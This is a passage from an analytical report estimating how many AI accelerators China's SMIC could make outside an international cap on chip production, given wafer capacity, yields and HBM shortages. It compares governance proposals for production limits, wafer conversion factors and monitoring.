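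Even that now looks too high. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) says CXMT had reportedly delayed its HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of 2026. In August, CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag, most of that memory will reach finished accelerators in 2027.

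Without the 240,000 950DTs, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall to about 1.26 million chips and 760,000 H100-equivalents. However, Huawei may have another HBM supplier. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, yet Huawei was shipping what it calls its own HBM without naming the source.

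Half of the chips in Epoch AI's forecast avoid the HBM shortage. The 950PR probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's bandwidth, which is half that of the 910C, and from an image in which the memory is too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The memory could also be a custom design. CXMT's LPDDR supply is also improving. In September it announced two higher-capacity LPDDR5X chips, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Using this type of memory in the 950PR lets Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT.

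### Whether SMIC has wafers to spare

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips, which includes both 950s and 910Cs, would require about 8,600 wafers a month at the middle yields. It would require 5,300 at the high yields and 15,100 at the low yields, and any TSMC dies still in stock would reduce these numbers. JP Morgan expects Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large dies in 2026, which adds perhaps 800 to 1,800 wafers a month. Phones add about 10,000, bringing the total to roughly 20,000 a month.

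That is less than half of the 42,000 Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026, but all of the capacity Nikkei's sources described in February. The claim that memory is the main limit therefore holds only if SMIC has expanded well beyond Nikkei's figure. It probably has, since chips finished late in 2026 come from wafers started in the spring, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Some observers consider wafers the tighter limit. Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as all severely constrained. A small designer with no allocation at SMIC is short of wafers even if Huawei's main shortage is something else. For Huawei, the most direct evidence suggests that memory is the tighter limit. Popa reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, Chinese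 AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. Popa also reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose.

### When wafers could become the limit again

If the memory shortage ended suddenly, SMIC's wafer supply would limit production almost at once. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die. At a 30% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, that would take about 43,000 wafers a month, or nearly all of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity by most estimates. The shortage could end if the US relaxed its controls on HBM or if Huawei used LPDDR in more of its chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include using more LPDDR.

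If only Chinese-made HBM were available, the change would come later. Epoch AI expects CXMT to be using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, and Huawei's output to reach about one million H100-equivalents that year. Each SMIC wafer currently provides about eight H100-equivalents after packaging, so at that rate Huawei would need only about 10,000 SMIC wafers a month.

In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, wafers would probably be the limit again by about 2030 unless China comes close to the 100,000 a month it is aiming for. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in this scenario. If SMIC's yield on dies of the 950's size rises to 55% and its transistor density by 20%, each wafer would provide about 15 H100-equivalents after packaging. Huawei would then need 67,000 to 100,000 wafers a month for accelerators alone, while SemiAnalysis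 expects SMIC to have 80,000 a month in 2027 for all its customers. Wafers could become the limit sooner if Huawei pairs more compute, and so more logic silicon, with each gigabyte of HBM.

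## Scenarios: how much an uncovered SMIC would weaken a cap on chip output

If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month to AI accelerators and Huawei could get memory for all of them, the chips would have about a tenth of the compute that Nvidia is shipping in 2026. If an agreement cut everyone else's output by 90%, these chips would supply half of the world's new AI compute. If memory were as scarce as it is in 2026, their share would be about a quarter.

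### Which proposals would cover SMIC

Most proposals for international AI agreements focus on the use of AI chips rather than their production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Two include caps on chip production, three include fab inspections, and six would track new chips from the factory. None is in force.

One of the two caps comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. The draft counts any chip made on a 28 nm process or better as advanced, and AI accelerators as a subset of advanced chips, so the Ascend dies SMIC makes fall well within its scope. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation and would also monitor HBM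 production. Any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft covers fabs according to what they make, so it would apply to SMIC even though SMIC uses DUV machines.

An executive council could then limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to prevent breakout, in which a country builds up chips or factories and then leaves the agreement to race for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but they give no figure. The council would start with the United States and China and act by consensus, so China could block any limit. TSMC would be covered only if Taiwan declared itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

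In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose the other cap, a system of national quotas and production licences modelled partly on OPEC's oil quotas. They want it to be global, but the examples they name are the US, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, not China. They would define the covered chips by measures such as compute density or memory bandwidth, and whether SMIC's output counts could depend on the threshold. A threshold set at the speed of an H100 would exclude both the Ascend 910C and the 950. Their list of equipment to track starts with EUV machines and includes inspection tools and equipment for making HBM, but it does not name DUV machines.

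Other proposals differ just as much in their coverage. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the US, China and any other country with advanced chip fabs negotiate an agreement that binds AI hardware makers in every country that signs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them, which could easily leave out SMIC's 7nm-class lines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes methods that would suit any fab, such as inspections to check that it makes no more than an agreed number of chips.

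Koopmanschap and Barten consider production controls feasible because production depends on so few companies: TSMC for advanced logic and packaging, three firms for HBM, and ASML for EUV machines. SMIC avoids most of these chokepoints, since it makes chips without EUV and Chinese companies are starting to make HBM. Its fabs are too big to hide, so covering them depends on whether China accepts inspections. MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. A coalition without China would only partly meet that condition.

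### The leak as a share of new compute

Let L be the compute made each year outside the cap and C the compute made under it:

L = uncovered wafers per year × compute per wafer

leak's share of new compute = L / (C + L)

SMIC could give accelerators 20,000 wafers a month if its advanced capacity were about 30,000 and phone chips took 10,000. A reasonable value for compute per wafer is 9.6 PFLOP/s, which lies between the middle estimates for the Ascend 910-series and the 950. The leak is then:

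20,000 × 12 × 9.6 PFLOP/s ≈ 2.3 million PFLOP/s, or about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year

Packaging losses would reduce this to about 1.9 million. The table's baseline for covered output is the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. TSMC also makes accelerators for other designers, so actual covered output is higher and the leak's shares are somewhat lower than shown.

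The table compares three cases. The second assumes that China meets its target of 100,000 wafers a month for all 7nm- and 5nm-class production and uses every wafer for accelerators. The third is limited by memory and uses Huawei's estimated 2026 output of about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, some of which may contain old TSMC dies.

| Cut in covered output | Covered output left, million H100-equivalents | Leak's share: 20,000 wafers a month (2.3 million) | Leak's share: 100,000 wafers a month (11.7 million) | Leak's share: memory-limited (0.8 million) |
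|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 9% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 11.5 | 17% | 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 50% | 84% | 26% |
| 99% | 0.23 | 91% | 98% | 78% |

The memory-limited case could describe the next few years reasonably well, since Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028. The 100,000-wafer case is closer to Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.

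Uncertainty about SMIC's yield matters most for a strict cap. At 20,000 wafers a month, the low and high estimates for a 950 wafer (5.1 and 17 PFLOP/s) imply 1.2 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be 35% to 64% of total output if the cap cut covered production by 90%, compared with 5% to 15% with no cut.

The cap can still be effective when SMIC's share is large. SMIC would make its chips with or without a cap, so the fall in total output is a better measure of the cap's effect. With 20,000 uncovered wafers a month, a 90% cut in covered output reduces the total by 82%, and a 99% cut reduces it by 90%. With 100,000 uncovered wafers a month, the same cuts reduce it by 60% and 66%. In that case, bringing SMIC into the agreement would achieve much more than deepening the cut from 90% to 99%.

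The leak's share of new compute also depends on the baseline year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. A 90% cut from that level would leave about 10 million, and a leak of 2.3 million would be 19% of new compute instead of 50%. Negotiators could also freeze covered output at its 2026 level. Output in 2028 would then be more than three-quarters below the expected level, but the leak would be only 9% of new compute.

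### How quickly uncovered chips could form a training cluster

The absolute amount of uncovered chip output matters for an agreement meant to stop dangerous training runs. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk from existing chips comes from the number that are unmonitored rather than their share of the world's stock.

Proposals measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of operations it uses. Their limits are a more useful yardstick than the largest current runs, because developers disclose too little about those runs for a reliable estimate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four proposals specify a limit. One would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1.

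The number of H100-equivalents needed for a run of F operations in t seconds is:

N = F / (989 × 10¹² × u × t)

Here u is the utilisation achieved in training, which Huawei has reported as 30% on Ascend chips. At 30% utilisation, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The next table shows how long each leak would take to supply enough chips, after packaging losses of 20% in the first two cases. It also includes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is well above every proposed limit.

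| Training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | 20,000 wafers a month | 100,000 wafers a month | Memory-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | under a day | a few hours | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 2.5 months | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.9 million | 2 years | 5 months | 5 years |

These times apply once production is running. A wafer that SMIC starts today takes about eight months to become finished chips, and building the data centre takes time too. The times also assume that all the chips go to one cluster, although Huawei sells to many customers.

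Utilisation could change the results several-fold. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation at FP8, which they call optimistic. At that rate, the 10²⁷ run would need only 117,000 H100-equivalents, or about three weeks of output at 20,000 wafers a month. At 15% utilisation at FP16, which is closer to what a simpler count of operations suggests for Huawei's run, it would need five months of output. Either way, an uncovered SMIC could supply a cluster for a prohibited run within a year, even with 2026's memory shortage.

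Such a cluster would be hard to hide. It would draw at least 390 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of about 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, and probably more because Huawei's chips are less efficient. They consider facilities above 10 MW mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the 20,000-wafer case, SMIC could make enough chips for a cluster at the top of that range in less than three weeks.

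Production limits alone would not prevent these runs, because many chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including 1.12 million attributed to China but not to any particular company. That stock may already be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement would therefore need to monitor existing chips as well as new ones, as the MIRI draft does.

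### If SMIC's wafers count one for one with TSMC's

Bringing SMIC under a cap raises the problem of how to count its wafers. If all of Nvidia's 2026 output were B300s, making them would take about 36,000 TSMC wafers a month, and a 90% cut would leave 3,600.

If the agreement also allowed SMIC 3,600 wafers a month, SMIC's chips would provide about 0.4 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with 2.3 million for TSMC's. The quotas would be equal, but China would get less than a fifth as much compute, so it would have little reason to accept the agreement.

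Counting wafers one for one also distorts a shared limit. If SMIC kept its 20,000 wafers, it would be counted as having 85% of world production while making only half of the compute. Closing capacity for 1,000 wafers at SMIC would earn as much credit as closing the same capacity at TSMC, but would remove far less compute. If countries could trade their quotas, they could move production from SMIC to TSMC and get about five times as much compute from each wafer moved, without breaking the limit.

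A conversion factor corrects for this:

counted wafers = TSMC wafers + SMIC wafers / r

A TSMC wafer of B300s carries about 5.3 times as much FP16 compute as a SMIC wafer of Ascend 950s, so each SMIC wafer counts as 0.19 of a TSMC wafer. A quota equivalent to 3,600 TSMC wafers would allow SMIC about 19,000 wafers. If the two sides had equal compute quotas and TSMC's output fell by 90%, SMIC would hardly have to cut its output at all. The cap would still stop SMIC from expanding to 100,000 wafers a month, which may be the cap's main value.

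Nobody outside the companies can calculate r precisely, and the estimate for these two chips ranges from 2.2 to 12. If negotiators allowed SMIC 19,000 wafers based on a factor of 5.3 and the true value were 2.2, SMIC would make 2.4 times the compute they had agreed to. Inspectors could narrow this range considerably if SMIC let them see test records for each wafer, since SMIC's yield is the largest unknown. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have manufacturers enter each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof log, but the log would need to include the number of working dies.

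A fixed factor would also go out of date. A TSMC wafer of Rubin dies has about 3.5 times the eight-bit compute of a B300 wafer, so TSMC's customers would get much more compute from the same quota. Better yields would also give SMIC's customers more compute from their quota. Negotiators could revise the factor every year, but each time they would have to argue again over how to share out compute.

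A limit set in H100-equivalents of finished chips would be simpler, with wafer counts used only as a check. The calculation would then exclude rejected dies and packaging failures. Scher and colleagues already define the H100-equivalent for their limits on clusters, by either FP16 speed or total processing performance. The agreement would have to specify one number format, because a B300 scores 35% higher at FP4 than at FP16. Inspectors would also need to account for working dies in storage, or a country could stockpile dies that wouldn't count toward the limit until they were packaged.

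### Reasons to expect a small leak

SMIC's wafers carry so little compute that matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 250,000 of them a month, several times SMIC's total advanced capacity. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need 11 million wafers to match Nvidia in 2027. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers a year in total. McGuire's estimate is probably too high, because Huawei has since announced faster chips, but 100,000 wafers a month would be enough only if the true number were a ninth of his estimate or less.

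Memory is the more immediate limit. An agreement that covered Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would make it harder for Huawei to get foreign HBM, even if neither SMIC nor China's memory makers took part. Smuggling could make up some of the loss. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would rise from about 1 million to 11 million H100-equivalents. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. But a strict cap would make AI chips scarcer, so buyers might be willing to pay far more than they do now.

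SMIC also depends on foreign tools and spare parts. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, so if China stayed out, SMIC would find it harder to expand and maintain its fabs. The United States may restrict supply even without an agreement. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, apparently the MATCH Act, that would bring Dutch and Japanese controls into line with tighter American ones.

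It is unclear how soon such measures would reduce output. According to Patel and colleagues, Dutch and Japanese controls have often followed American ones six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies have used the gaps to order years' worth of equipment. SMIC also may not need many more lithography machines. At the 2.75 finished wafers per machine-hour that SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023, about 50 immersion machines running without a break could expose 100,000 7nm wafers a month. SMIC would need more machines than that in practice, because N+3 probably needs more exposures per wafer and real machines need maintenance, but the number is still modest compared with the 130 that ASML makes each year. A shortage of parts, servicing or inspection tools would probably hurt SMIC sooner.

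### Reasons to expect a larger leak

A cap would push customers towards uncovered fabs such as SMIC, which already has more demand than it can meet. Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, report that demand from the AI industry is still strong. More orders would not immediately increase SMIC's wafer output, but they would let it raise prices, which James reports it is already doing, and spend the money on new capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that restricting access to advanced chips encourages countries to develop their own supply chains.

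SMIC could also make more accelerators without expanding by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their phone processors made at TSMC, so Huawei could cut back its own phone chips without leaving China short of phones. A cap that covered only AI chips would make this easier, because TSMC would have spare capacity for phone processors. If phone chips take 10,000 SMIC wafers a month, switching all of them to accelerators would increase the 20,000-wafer leak by half, provided there was enough memory for the extra accelerators.

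Better yields would increase the compute produced outside the cap even if SMIC made no more wafers. If the yield on the Ascend 950's dies rose from 35% to 55%, each wafer would provide 57% more compute. Patel and colleagues consider their yield forecasts conservative and expect SMIC's best engineers to keep working on yields. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better chip designs and manufacturing methods, but this would bind SMIC only if China joined. Even then, prohibited research would be hard to distinguish from routine work to reduce defects.

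At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC's customers would also accumulate about 5.6 million H100-equivalents of uncovered chips over three years, allowing for packaging losses. That is less than a quarter of what Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026 alone, so countries inside the agreement would have far more compute for some time. Their advantage would shrink as their chips wore out, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a strict cap would not allow full replacement.

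Better algorithms could also make each chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a cluster of 43,000 H100-equivalents could do what had taken 390,000. SMIC could make enough chips for the smaller cluster in just over a week at 20,000 wafers a month, or in under three weeks at the memory-limited rate.
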